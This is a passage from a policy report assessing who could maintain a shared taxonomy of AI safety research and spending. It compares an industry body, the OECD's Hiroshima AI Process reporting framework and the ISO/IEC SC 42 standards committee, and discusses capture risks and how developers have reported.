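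|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | No published rules |
| Duty to take part | US law requires most brokers dealing with the public to join | Voluntary at first, then compulsory tests for frontier models in the US market | No legal duty |
| Government supervisor | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Federal oversight | None |
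| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Could keep a model off the US market once tests are compulsory | No published powers |

The board's makeup matters most when member companies share an interest. TechCentral described the board in Hassabis's plan as having an independent majority, but in his essay Hassabis promises only that independent experts will sit on it. A board of three independents and six company representatives would fit that wording, and the companies could outvote the independents on every boundary case. FINRA's rule prevents its industry governors from carrying a vote without support from other governors.

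Compulsory membership limits the threat of leaving. A broker that dislikes a FINRA decision can appeal, but it can't resign and keep selling shares to the public. An AI company that disliked a ruling on RLHF could leave a voluntary authority, stop paying its fee and publish its own safety share. Amodei makes a similar argument about safety rules in general. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation on testing, auditing and the pace of development, and Ya Libnan quotes him as saying that only law can ensure "universal compliance".

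Outsiders can also complain to FINRA's supervisor, the SEC, which must approve most of FINRA's rule changes, usually after inviting public comment, and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. If the planned authority let companies count all mixed training as safety work, an investor who objected could write to the authority but could not ask a public body to reverse the rule. As reported in September, the authority is more like a trade association than like FINRA. The comparison with FINRA would be fair for a version of Hassabis's proposal with an independent majority and a legal duty to take part.

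### Meta's objection

Meta has a seat on the Forum's board but opposes a new joint body. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Zuckerberg argued publicly on 15 September that companies already have enough reason to act safely, because unsafe models would lose customers and expose their makers to lawsuits. He said every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train at a safe pace (Associated Press, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse AI agent by several months without asking rivals to do the same.

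This is mainly an argument against coordinating the pace of development, and it is much weaker against a taxonomy. Customers can reward the safer company only if they can tell which one it is, and today they can't even compare safety staff. Zuckerberg's reliance on competition gives Meta a reason to want comparable figures, though not necessarily to want its rivals to define them. Meta has also made at least one shared commitment by signing the White House Accord.

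The legal risk of cooperation among rivals is harder to dismiss. Constantin (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's competitors now use Zuckerberg's argument about competition and liability. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*). A published list of categories would carry little antitrust risk, but competitors could face a good deal if they shared detailed research budgets. An industry custodian would therefore need an outside accountant or similar intermediary to hold those budgets.

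Smaller companies object for a different reason. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect. Meta's absence would leave a large gap in an industry taxonomy, but Meta could choose to join later. A company such as Cohere might be unable to afford to report under categories that suited the internal structure of much larger firms.

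### What industry would gain and lose as custodian

The most practical argument for having industry maintain the taxonomy is access to internal budgets. Developers might give an association they control information that they won't give the Future of Life Institute, and the Forum has some experience with sensitive material. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That agreement doesn't cover budgets, and companies have less reason to share them. They benefit from sharing news of attacks that could hit any of them, but gain nothing comparable from showing a rival how many people work on interpretability. The Forum could therefore plausibly obtain spending figures, but this is untested.

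The argument from companies' technical knowledge is stronger. The evaluation taxonomy distinguishes tests before and after safeguards, which an accountant might well group together. People who run training also know when a project described as safety research is really product development, and could help a custodian write questions that reveal the difference. But any custodian could get this knowledge by inviting them to comment, so it is a better reason to consult companies than to let them decide.

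Industry also has an advantage in speed, at least for first drafts. Between October 2023 and July 2026 the Forum published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, and its income was at most $3 million in each year for which it has published accounts. A custodian must also revise old texts, and the Forum has not yet built a record of doing so.

Despite these advantages, the members have an interest in how boundary cases are decided, because a single ruling can more than double a reported safety share. Rivalry between companies would not necessarily correct a generous rule. If every member does a lot of mixed training, counting it as safety work raises every member's share, so none has a reason to object. A company that does mostly plain safety work would object because its lead would shrink, but it would have only one vote. Readers who take no part in the decision lose the most from an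 inflated figure.

Two chief executives have already described AI safety work in very different terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them, informing the public about them, and advocating regulation. Zuckerberg said that Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people, and he called this one of the best ways to develop AI safely, since it leaves less for systems that improve themselves. Taken literally, Amodei's account would count public relations and policy staff as safety, and Zuckerberg's could count most of the computing power that runs Meta's products. Both men may well believe what they say, but each defines safety in a way that makes his own company look good.

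In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) raises the same conflict about pacing the industry. He grants that Amodei's fears may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A high safety share would help a company in that position reassure investors. Ya Libnan reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked Amodei's legislative plan as regulatory capture because large labs can absorb fixed costs that small companies cannot. Sacks was not discussing a taxonomy, and there is no evidence that the Forum or the planned authority has used definitions to shut out rivals.

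The Forum says it avoids lobbying, but it can still shape policy. It has sent US agencies five formal comments since September 2024, and it testified before a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. If lawmakers set a minimum safety share and looked for an existing definition, a Forum taxonomy might be the only one available, and its treatment of mixed training would become law by default. Reporting plain and mixed work on separate lines would limit the harm. The Forum could adopt that format without changing its board or its funding, but its members would have to agree to publish the less flattering number beside the other.

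## The OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Governments provide most of its money, so AI developers could not threaten its budget by leaving, as they could the Frontier Model Forum's. Through the HAIP reporting framework, the OECD collects and publishes developers' descriptions of their safety practices, including research. This has brought it into regular contact with several frontier developers but has not produced comparable figures on safety work. The OECD also maintains the Frascati Manual, the international standard for deciding what counts as research and development (R&D) in official statistics, which countries have used for decades to produce comparable R&D figures.

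### How the G7 gave the OECD the task

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, its ministers adopted a policy framework that included a voluntary code of conduct, with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, they committed to finding a way to monitor how organisations applied the code. A G7 working group then asked the OECD to develop a reporting framework for this and oversaw the drafting, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. Experts from business, universities, civil society and research institutes commented on the draft. Twenty organisations in 10 countries tested it between July and September 2024, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The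 OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

The G7 asked the OECD to monitor a code of conduct, which is a narrower job than maintaining a taxonomy. The request doesn't cover deciding whether a company's project counts as safety work, so the OECD would need a new mandate from the G7 or its own members to do that.

Companies had a large part in designing the questions. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 participants in the task force that informed the design, and 14 of them are companies or parts of companies. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum took part, with Google and Google DeepMind listed separately. The three participants that are not companies were a German AI research centre, France's national metrology laboratory and SaferAI, a French non-profit. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* describes the organisation as "informed by leading AI developers".

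The first version of the framework asked open questions that companies could answer as briefly as they liked. This suited companies that wanted to disclose little, but it also suited small firms and research bodies that could not have filled in a detailed form about model training, so the format alone doesn't show industry capture.

### Who may report and what the OECD checks

Under the first version's rules, an organisation could report if it was based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy), or that had signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai cannot report.

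The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, checked that each organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had provided working links, but not whether its answers were true. Organisations had to attest that their answers were accurate and file again at least every 12 months. The OECD could ask for supporting information that it would not publish, and could remove an organisation from its public list for missing the annual deadline, giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report.

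Version 2.0, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026, doesn't appear to have made these checks stricter. In June, the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed the same three checks and the same grounds for removal, still under a heading for the version 2.0 pilot. By the end of November, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* included a broader disclaimer that the organisation "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content of submissions before publication. Staff may still check a company's location and its links, perhaps after publication, but the OECD doesn't explain how the disclaimer fits with the earlier rules. Either way, a company could overstate its safety research and the OECD would publish the claim without testing it.

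Under the same disclaimer, organisations are to leave out confidential and proprietary information, so a developer that treats its safety budget as a trade secret could not report it this way. The OECD can also request non-public information, which might offer another channel, but the published rules do not describe how staff would store or protect it.

### What the OECD asks about safety research

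The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had a section on research and investment to advance AI safety. The section's first question was how an organisation advances research and investment in eight areas: security, safety, "bias and disinformation", fairness, "explainability and interpretability", transparency, robustness and trustworthiness. A later question was about joint projects and investments in safety research. An organisation could answer each question with a sentence, several pages or a link.

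Question 28 in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces the open question with tick-boxes. An organisation can tick security, safety, data quality and representativeness, information integrity, system performance and outcomes, explainability or interpretability, transparency, and robustness or reliability, or add an area of its own. It then describes its main initiatives, for which the OECD suggests examples such as dedicated safety teams, funding for research programmes and open-source safety tools.

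Neither version includes definitions of the areas or a question about how much an organisation spends on them. A developer with 200 interpretability researchers and one with a single part-time researcher can tick the same box. The areas also overlap. A team that searches a model for signs of deception could tick "safety", "interpretability" or both. Ticking both is harmless in a list of interests, but in a budget it would count the same salaries twice.

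"System performance and outcomes" causes more trouble, because the OECD gives accuracy and consistency as examples. A company that only made its model more accurate could truthfully tick a box in a section about advancing AI safety. An inaccurate model can hurt people who rely on it for medical advice, but a taxonomy that counted all accuracy research as safety would remove much of the distinction between safety and capabilities.

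If there were a series of figures, the change of categories between versions would also make it inconsistent. "Fairness" and "trustworthiness" no longer appear, "bias and disinformation" seems to have become two boxes with different names, and system performance is new. The OECD's announcement of version 2.0 (OECD, 2026) describes aims of the revision, such as a simpler form and questions suited to each organisation's role, but does not map the old areas to the new ones.

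The OECD does ask about cost at the end of version 2.0's transparency section, where it invites organisations to estimate the staff time and annual expense of their compliance activities. The question is optional and its wording appears unfinished, but it shows that the OECD is willing to ask about money. A similar question about safety research would need definitions first.

### What three frontier developers answered

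Anthropic, Google and OpenAI filed in April 2025, using the first version. Their answers on safety research differ so much in form that a reader can't compare them even as descriptions.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers every question on research and investment by naming sections of the company's Transparency Hub, which is part of its website. Anthropic updated the hub's page on voluntary commitments in July 2026, so someone who follows the reference now may read text written 15 months after the report, and nothing in the report shows what has changed. This is a nuisance when describing a single year, but it would make comparisons between years unreliable.

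OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives more detail. The company wrote that it invests "heavily" in internal research. It described research on interpretability and bias, grants and fellowships for outside researchers, and dedicated teams that probe models for failures. It did not say how many people or how much money this involved. When the OECD asked about joint projects and investments in safety research, OpenAI referred readers to an earlier answer, most of which is about labelling and watermarking AI-generated content.

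Google reported more than 300 papers on "responsible AI" and described research on misuse, dangerous capabilities and other emerging risks. It also cited the AI Safety Fund, which it helped to found. An outsider could sort the papers using a definition like the Emerging Technology Observatory's. Some would probably not count as safety research, since Google's examples of its work range from cybersecurity to health equity. The number of papers also doesn't show what the research cost or include work that Google didn't publish.

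| Developer | What it reported about safety research | Amount for safety research | Sums it gave for other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | References to sections of its website | None | None |
| Google | Over 300 papers on responsible AI, research themes, the AI Safety Fund | None | $120 million for AI education and training, $25 million for projects on the UN's development goals |
| OpenAI | Teams, research themes, grants and partnerships | None | A $2 million fund with Microsoft for AI education |

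Google and OpenAI published sums for education and charitable projects, where a large figure is good publicity and gives rivals little useful information. They may not have published figures for internal safety research because those could reveal a company's priorities or look small beside its total budget, or because nobody asked for them. The reports don't show which reason mattered most, but asking companies for amounts under clear definitions would test this.

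### What the studies of the first reports found

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. Announcing the analysis, the OECD (2025) said many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. The OECD does not verify the reports, so this is evidence of what organisations say they do. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the analysis also revealed wide variation between the reports, partly because the form had so little structure.

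Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 organisations about the reporting process. All had filed reports, and most were Japanese companies, though four were American. The researchers then held a meeting with other interested groups. They heard different motives for taking part in the process and concerns about the trade-off between flexible and standardised answers. Participants also objected when the researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Any custodian could face the same objection, because comparable safety shares would let anybody rank the companies, even if the custodian published no ranking.

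The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, published the fullest outside study in January 2026. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports then available, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed designers of the framework, companies that might use it, and civil society groups. Unlike the earlier researchers, they also sought out organisations that had not filed reports. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey is useful for identifying opinions and complaints but not for estimating how common they are.

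Bogen and colleagues found that the flexibility that let different kinds of organisations take part also made their reports hard to compare. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote primarily as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions lists 10 pages for Anthropic, 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents.

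The reports were also hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly distinguish measures in place from plans and pilots. They described safety evaluations but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show whether their methods worked. Bogen and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how. They also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, despite having the staff to give more.

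The researchers recommended adding quantitative measures, explaining which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, and keeping a stable core of questions while updating the rest. A taxonomy would need all of these, though the recommendations concern risk management in general and do not mention a common definition of safety spending. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted donations to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business before publication. The study nonetheless criticised the kind of report these companies had filed, and anyone can check its main findings against the published reports.

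### Who has reported since version 2.0

When the OECD announced version 2.0, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. On 30 November 2026 the OECD listed 35 reports from that year, 31 of them published on 2 October. They include reports from Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which was not on the list of organisations that had pledged. One entry has no name but appears to be Google's, whose 2025 entry is also unnamed. The list doesn't show which version of the form each organisation used, but most of them probably used the new one.

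Amazon and Mistral had no 2026 report on the list, and fewer than half of the organisations that had pledged to file had done so. Amazon's previous report dated from 31 October 2025, so it had passed the 12-month limit. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been late, each publishing its two reports more than 17 months apart, perhaps because the OECD was preparing the new form for much of that time. An annual comparison of spending would need a firmer timetable.

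The number of reports rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 in 2026, but most of the growth came from organisations outside the group that a safety taxonomy would mainly cover. French organisations filed none of the reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. They include the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, only Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google had filed reports.

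The OECD planned to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, but it does not appear to have published that review yet. When it does, the review will be worth checking to see whether it tries to compare answers to question 28, and whether the tick-boxes led companies to write more precise descriptions or shorter ones.

### How the OECD maintains the Frascati Manual

The OECD's work on R&D statistics is a closer precedent for a taxonomy of safety spending than the HAIP questionnaire is. In 1963, experts from OECD member countries met in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how to measure research, because countries were using different definitions. The resulting manual is in its seventh edition, published in 2015. National experts on science and technology indicators negotiate changes to it in an OECD working party, with the Secretariat's support. They come mostly from statistical offices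 and research ministries, so they know what a company can realistically answer in a survey.

Under the manual, an activity counts as R&D only if it aims at new findings, rests on original ideas, has an uncertain outcome, follows a plan and budget, and leads to results that others could use or reproduce. A study of how a model represents false statements would normally qualify, but running a finished filter over customers' messages would not, because nobody is trying to discover anything new. The manual also has rules for difficult cases. For example, a drug trial run after the medicine goes on sale counts as R&D only if it leads to a further scientific or technological advance. A custodian could write a similar rule for monitoring an AI model after its release, so that companies counted investigations of new kinds of failure as research but not routine monitoring.

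The manual's rules for counting people would apply to AI safety work almost unchanged. It distinguishes the number of people who do any R&D from full-time equivalents, which add up the shares of working time they spend on it. Suppose ten engineers in a product team each spend 30 percent of their time on safety research. The headcount would be ten and the full-time equivalent three. The count would be zero under the Future of Life Institute's instruction to count people once, by primary team. Any of the three figures could be useful, but a company should not be able to choose which one it reports.

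The manual also separates research an organisation carries out itself from research it pays others to do. This prevents statisticians from counting the same project twice, once in the funder's accounts and once in the laboratory's. Under that rule, a company's payment to the AI Safety Fund would appear on its own line as outside research. The OECD publishes notes on changes in method that break the continuity of a country's figures, a practice that would be useful for a taxonomy that will need to change often.

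Identifying safety research would still require new rules, because the manual's five conditions separate research from other work, whatever its purpose. Research to make a model better at writing code can meet them as easily as research to stop it from deceiving people. The manual does provide a way to classify government R&D budgets by their main objective, such as defence or health. A custodian using that method would have to count training with mixed purposes entirely as safety or not at all. Splitting the cost by purpose would avoid this, but the Frascati method does not provide a way to decide how much to assign to each.

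Much safety work is also outside R&D. Content filtering, routine incident response and security guards for computer equipment may prevent serious harm without producing new knowledge. A custodian that started from the manual would need a second set of categories for this work. Otherwise, its figures would favour companies that do research over companies that apply existing safeguards.

The manual's timetable would be a serious problem. Its seven editions span 52 years, an average of more than eight years apart, and the seventh came 13 years after the sixth. The slow pace is partly deliberate, since each change can disrupt statistics in dozens of countries. The OECD can issue supplementary guidance between editions, and it wrote and launched the second version of the HAIP form within 16 months of the first. But a questionnaire is easier to change than a statistical definition, because nobody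 has to recalculate old figures when a question is added. An AI taxonomy would probably need a small expert group with authority to issue interim rulings between full revisions.

The OECD also doesn't usually rule on a particular company's research. National statistical offices collect the data, deal with individual companies and publish totals, often withholding any that would reveal one respondent's figure. This protects companies well when a survey covers thousands of them, but it works badly for frontier AI because some countries have only one or two developers. France's total might be little more than Mistral's figure, so the French office might have to withhold it. To compare companies, investors and legislators would also need each developer's permission or a law requiring disclosure.

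### Who would decide and who would comply

OECD members generally decide by mutual agreement, and each government has one vote. A country can abstain without stopping the others, but an objection can delay a decision or force a compromise. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government's position would matter more than its single vote suggests. It could try to weaken or delay a definition that it thought put American companies at a disadvantage. But consensus also makes it harder for any one company to change the text by persuading a single ministry. To limit delays, members could approve only the taxonomy's main structure and leave boundary cases to experts working under published rules.

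China's absence is harder to remedy. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening HAIP reporting to all members of its Friends Group, the 57 countries and one region that support the process. Organisations from 13 of those countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, were excluded at the time of the study. Admitting them would extend the framework's reach, but not to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Countries outside the OECD also use its Frascati Manual, and the OECD publishes R&D figures for China, so a Chinese ministry might likewise adopt a useful safety taxonomy without having voted on it. But the precedent is limited, because national R&D totals are less sensitive than a comparison of individual Chinese and American companies.

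The OECD's defenders present voluntary filing as a beginning. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* argues that standard disclosures create a baseline on which later standards can build. Another OECD post, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, relays several participants' view that companies should be celebrated, not punished, for publishing even a modest report. This approach may well bring in companies that have never reported before. A speaker at an event recorded by the University of Tokyo (2026) said that seven Japanese companies had filed at first and two more had joined since.

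But the approach also gives the OECD a reason to avoid questions that companies don't want to answer. If it judges the framework by the number of reports, asking about safety budgets is risky, because companies can respond by not filing. During the version 2.0 pilot, the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that the form would take an organisation three to four hours to fill in, depending on how easily it could gather the information. Working out how thousands of employees divide their time between safety and other work would take much longer, and the figure might embarrass the company.

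Governments could change these incentives without giving the OECD new powers. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments might count meaningful HAIP reports in a company's favour when they buy AI systems or award funding. A government could go further and require its own developers to report safety staff and spending in the OECD's categories, much as many countries require companies to answer R&D surveys. The OECD would write the definitions, while a national authority would collect the figures and deal with companies that refused to report.

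## ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international standards committee for AI

SC 42 writes international standards for AI, and China would have a vote on any taxonomy it produced, which it does not have at the OECD. The committee is part of JTC 1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly to set standards for information technology. JTC 1 created SC 42 in 2017, and the committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its best-known texts are an AI vocabulary and a management standard for organisations that make or use AI. It does not appear to have written anything that classifies safety research or spending.

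### How countries and experts take part

Each country joins through one national standards body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Germany's DIN or the Standardization Administration of China. Participating members must vote on drafts, while observing members mainly follow the work and comment. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had 49 participating and 26 observing members in September 2025. It had 31 and 16 in December 2020, according to an archived ISO page.

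ANSI holds the secretariat, which organises meetings and ballots. The chair, Wael William Diab, also comes from the American body, and his term runs to the end of 2027. The rules require both to act neutrally.

National bodies appoint the experts who write the texts in working groups. More than 800 experts take part in SC 42, and about 250 people attend each full meeting, half of them online. ISO and IEC do not pay the experts; their employers usually do. The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' joint rulebook, count experts' time and travel as part of a standard's total cost, along with spending by national bodies. Dues from national bodies largely fund the offices in Geneva, so an AI company could not threaten SC 42's budget by withdrawing a fee. It could, however, gain influence by paying several employees to do drafting work that a university or charity cannot afford.

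Some international bodies and interest groups can read the committee's documents and contribute to its work but cannot vote. In June 2026, ISO listed the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI among them, but not the Frontier Model Forum. One OECD proposal has become an SC 42 project, so a taxonomy drafted outside the committee could become one the same way.

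### From proposal to published standard

A full international standard normally goes through these stages. JTC 1 adds some procedures of its own in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024).

| Stage | What it takes to pass | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, with at least five offering experts | 12-week ballot |
| Drafting | Consensus in the working group and committee | Most of the project's 18, 24 or 36 months |
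| Draft standard | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week ballot |
| Final draft | The same two thresholds | Two-month ballot, which the committee can skip if the text needs no technical changes |
| Periodic review | Members decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard | Within five years of publication |

According to ISO, countries outside the committee can also vote on the draft standard, and their votes count towards the limit of one-quarter against. If all 49 participating members voted, 33 would have to approve the text. If 60 countries voted in total, 16 votes against would defeat it.

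The United States, China and France, home to all nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, could not block a taxonomy without votes from other countries. This limits the power of governments that want to protect their own companies, but most of the voters would be national bodies from countries without a frontier developer, and they might know little about how such a company organises its research.

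SC 42 could save time by publishing a technical specification, a less formal document that needs two-thirds support from participating members but no worldwide ballot. The committee would have to review it within three years. This format would suit a first taxonomy better than a full standard, though three years is a long time to leave a disputed category unchanged.

### How the AI vocabulary fell behind

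ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, usually known as ISO/IEC 22989, gives other standards a common set of terms. The 60-page standard came out on 19 July 2022, four months before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made generative AI familiar to the public.

SC 42 has been slow to add the missing terms. DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) gives 24 May 2024 as the start date of the project for a first amendment, on generative AI. The 12-page draft defines terms for generative systems and foundation models, which developers can adapt to many uses. Voting on the draft closed on 18 November 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* still listed the close of voting as the latest stage in May 2026. ISO/IEC's listing for the European version gives a publication date of 17 March 2027, which would be almost three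 years after the project began. According to DIN, work on a second amendment began in October 2025, before the first was finished.

A custodian could borrow some definitions from the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. It describes explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. Under the standard, a system is controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in how it works, and robust if it maintains its level of performance under any circumstances.

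These definitions describe properties of a system, whereas a safety taxonomy has to classify the work people do. If a team trains a coding model to perform as well in rare programming languages as in common ones, the model becomes more robust in the vocabulary's sense, but most people would call the project capabilities work. Making a model's refusals hold up against unusual prompts also improves robustness, and is plainly safety work. The vocabulary has no rule for telling the two projects apart, because defining system properties doesn't require one.

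### Why certification is not classification

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks. Independent auditors can certify a company against it. In July 2025 SC 42 added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for those auditors. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) cites Anthropic as one of the organisations using ISO/IEC 42001.

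A certificate shows that an auditor found the required management system in place, but not how many people work on safety or what they cost. A company that spent 2 percent of its research budget on safety and one that spent 20 percent could both earn the certificate if each had the right procedures and followed them.

A statistical classification has to treat a boundary case such as RLHF the same way for every company. An auditor, however, decides only whether one client meets the standard, and another auditor may read the same clause differently. SC 42 can clarify a standard by amending it, but it does not rule on individual companies' projects.

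For some standards, ISO appoints a maintenance agency to update lists between editions under agreed rules. A Swiss financial company maintains ISO 4217, the standard for three-letter currency codes, so a new currency can get a code without waiting for a new edition. SC 42 could likewise approve the main categories of a safety taxonomy and leave boundary cases to an agency. But companies have far more at stake in a ruling on mixed training than in a currency code, so the agency would need much stronger safeguards against capture.

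None of SC 42's known projects would provide a shared taxonomy of AI safety work and spending. By September 2025 the committee had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way. Its new areas included AI incident reporting, risks in generative AI, a series on testing AI systems and a taxonomy for language-processing systems. The committee's plan also lists "taxonomy" without explanation, but it doesn't mention staff, budgets or research spending. A September 2025 technical specification describes methods for achieving explainability and interpretability. It could help someone define an interpretability category, but it isn't a scheme for sorting a company's research.

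### Who attends and who drafts

Each country has one vote, but attendance is much less equal. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes or drafts AI standards, which is partly why they relied on interviews with 50 experts. The most detailed count available covers a different committee, JTC 21, which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. JTC 21 writes standards that companies will be able to use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

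Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people involved in JTC 21 (*Bias baked in*, 2025). It found that 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Huawei were among the companies with several people on the committee. The observatory counted one current and two recent Google employees, which probably explains why Euronews (2025) reported at least three from Google.

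The observatory found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee, and added others from posts and conference biographies. It could not confirm every membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the count missed at least 57 people. If the total was exactly 200 and everyone the observatory identified was a member, the true share for companies and consultancies could be between 39 and 68 percent, depending on who was missing. People whose job is to represent a company may well be more likely to mention the committee online, though the observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who does so.

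In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of JTC 21's experts and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed by then, or the questionnaire may have counted some self-employed consultants as independents whom the observatory would have grouped with industry. Outsiders can't tell, because the results are on an internal platform and the Commission did not say how many people had replied.

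CEN and CENELEC have tried to widen participation. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) describes the inclusiveness group, which a trade union representative has led from the start. In an annex to the Commission's reply, the two organisations said they had informed the public more than they usually do, through a website and a newsletter, and that anyone can comment on finished drafts. Their rules still keep working documents private. The membership list names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

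In April 2026, the European Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but found that important questions remained about access to minutes and membership (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Most experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, described prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation in JTC 21.

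This evidence applies to SC 42 only indirectly, because JTC 21 is a European committee. The EU pays some consumer, environmental, union and small-business groups to take part in European standards work. SC 42 offers no equivalent funding, so its mix of participants could easily be less balanced. Unnamed participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 consisted almost entirely of people from large technology companies, but the organization's only figures came from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general.

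National committees are better evidence because the same committee often prepares a country's position for both SC 42 and JTC 21. The observatory found that companies supplied more than half the members of the British, French and Dutch committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational can join several national committees through its local offices. One expert recalled delegates from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to have the same manager. An officer of one national committee said about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

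SC 42's list of officers also leaves out some corporate ties, because it gives each officer's national body but not their employer. The chair is listed under the United States, but Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that he was a vice president at the research arm of Huawei, a Chinese company. It also described the editor of ISO/IEC 42001 as a Microsoft employee. By September 2025 she led the working group responsible for the AI vocabulary and was listed under Ireland. Neither tie proves capture, but readers can't use the list alone to check for conflicts of interest.

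The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is more direct evidence that definitions can suit companies better than the public. Some participants wanted JTC 21 to adopt the standard for the AI Act. The Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because it deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. One expert who worked on both committees told the observatory that the international definition of risk would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against profit, and that nobody had challenged it in SC 42. A taxonomy built on that definition might count work to prevent lawsuits or bad publicity as safety spending.

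Most of the companies in this evidence are established technology firms. Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't name OpenAI or Anthropic among the participants it found, though their staff may attend without publicizing it. Companies could therefore have a lot of influence over SC 42 while the committee still lacks people who know how a frontier developer divides its safety research.

### Recognition, China and the price of a standard

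A taxonomy published by ISO would start with a good reputation among governments and companies. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees credited the main international standards bodies with strong reputations, robust procedures and broad representation. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, but those rules concern products and might not cover a requirement to report spending.

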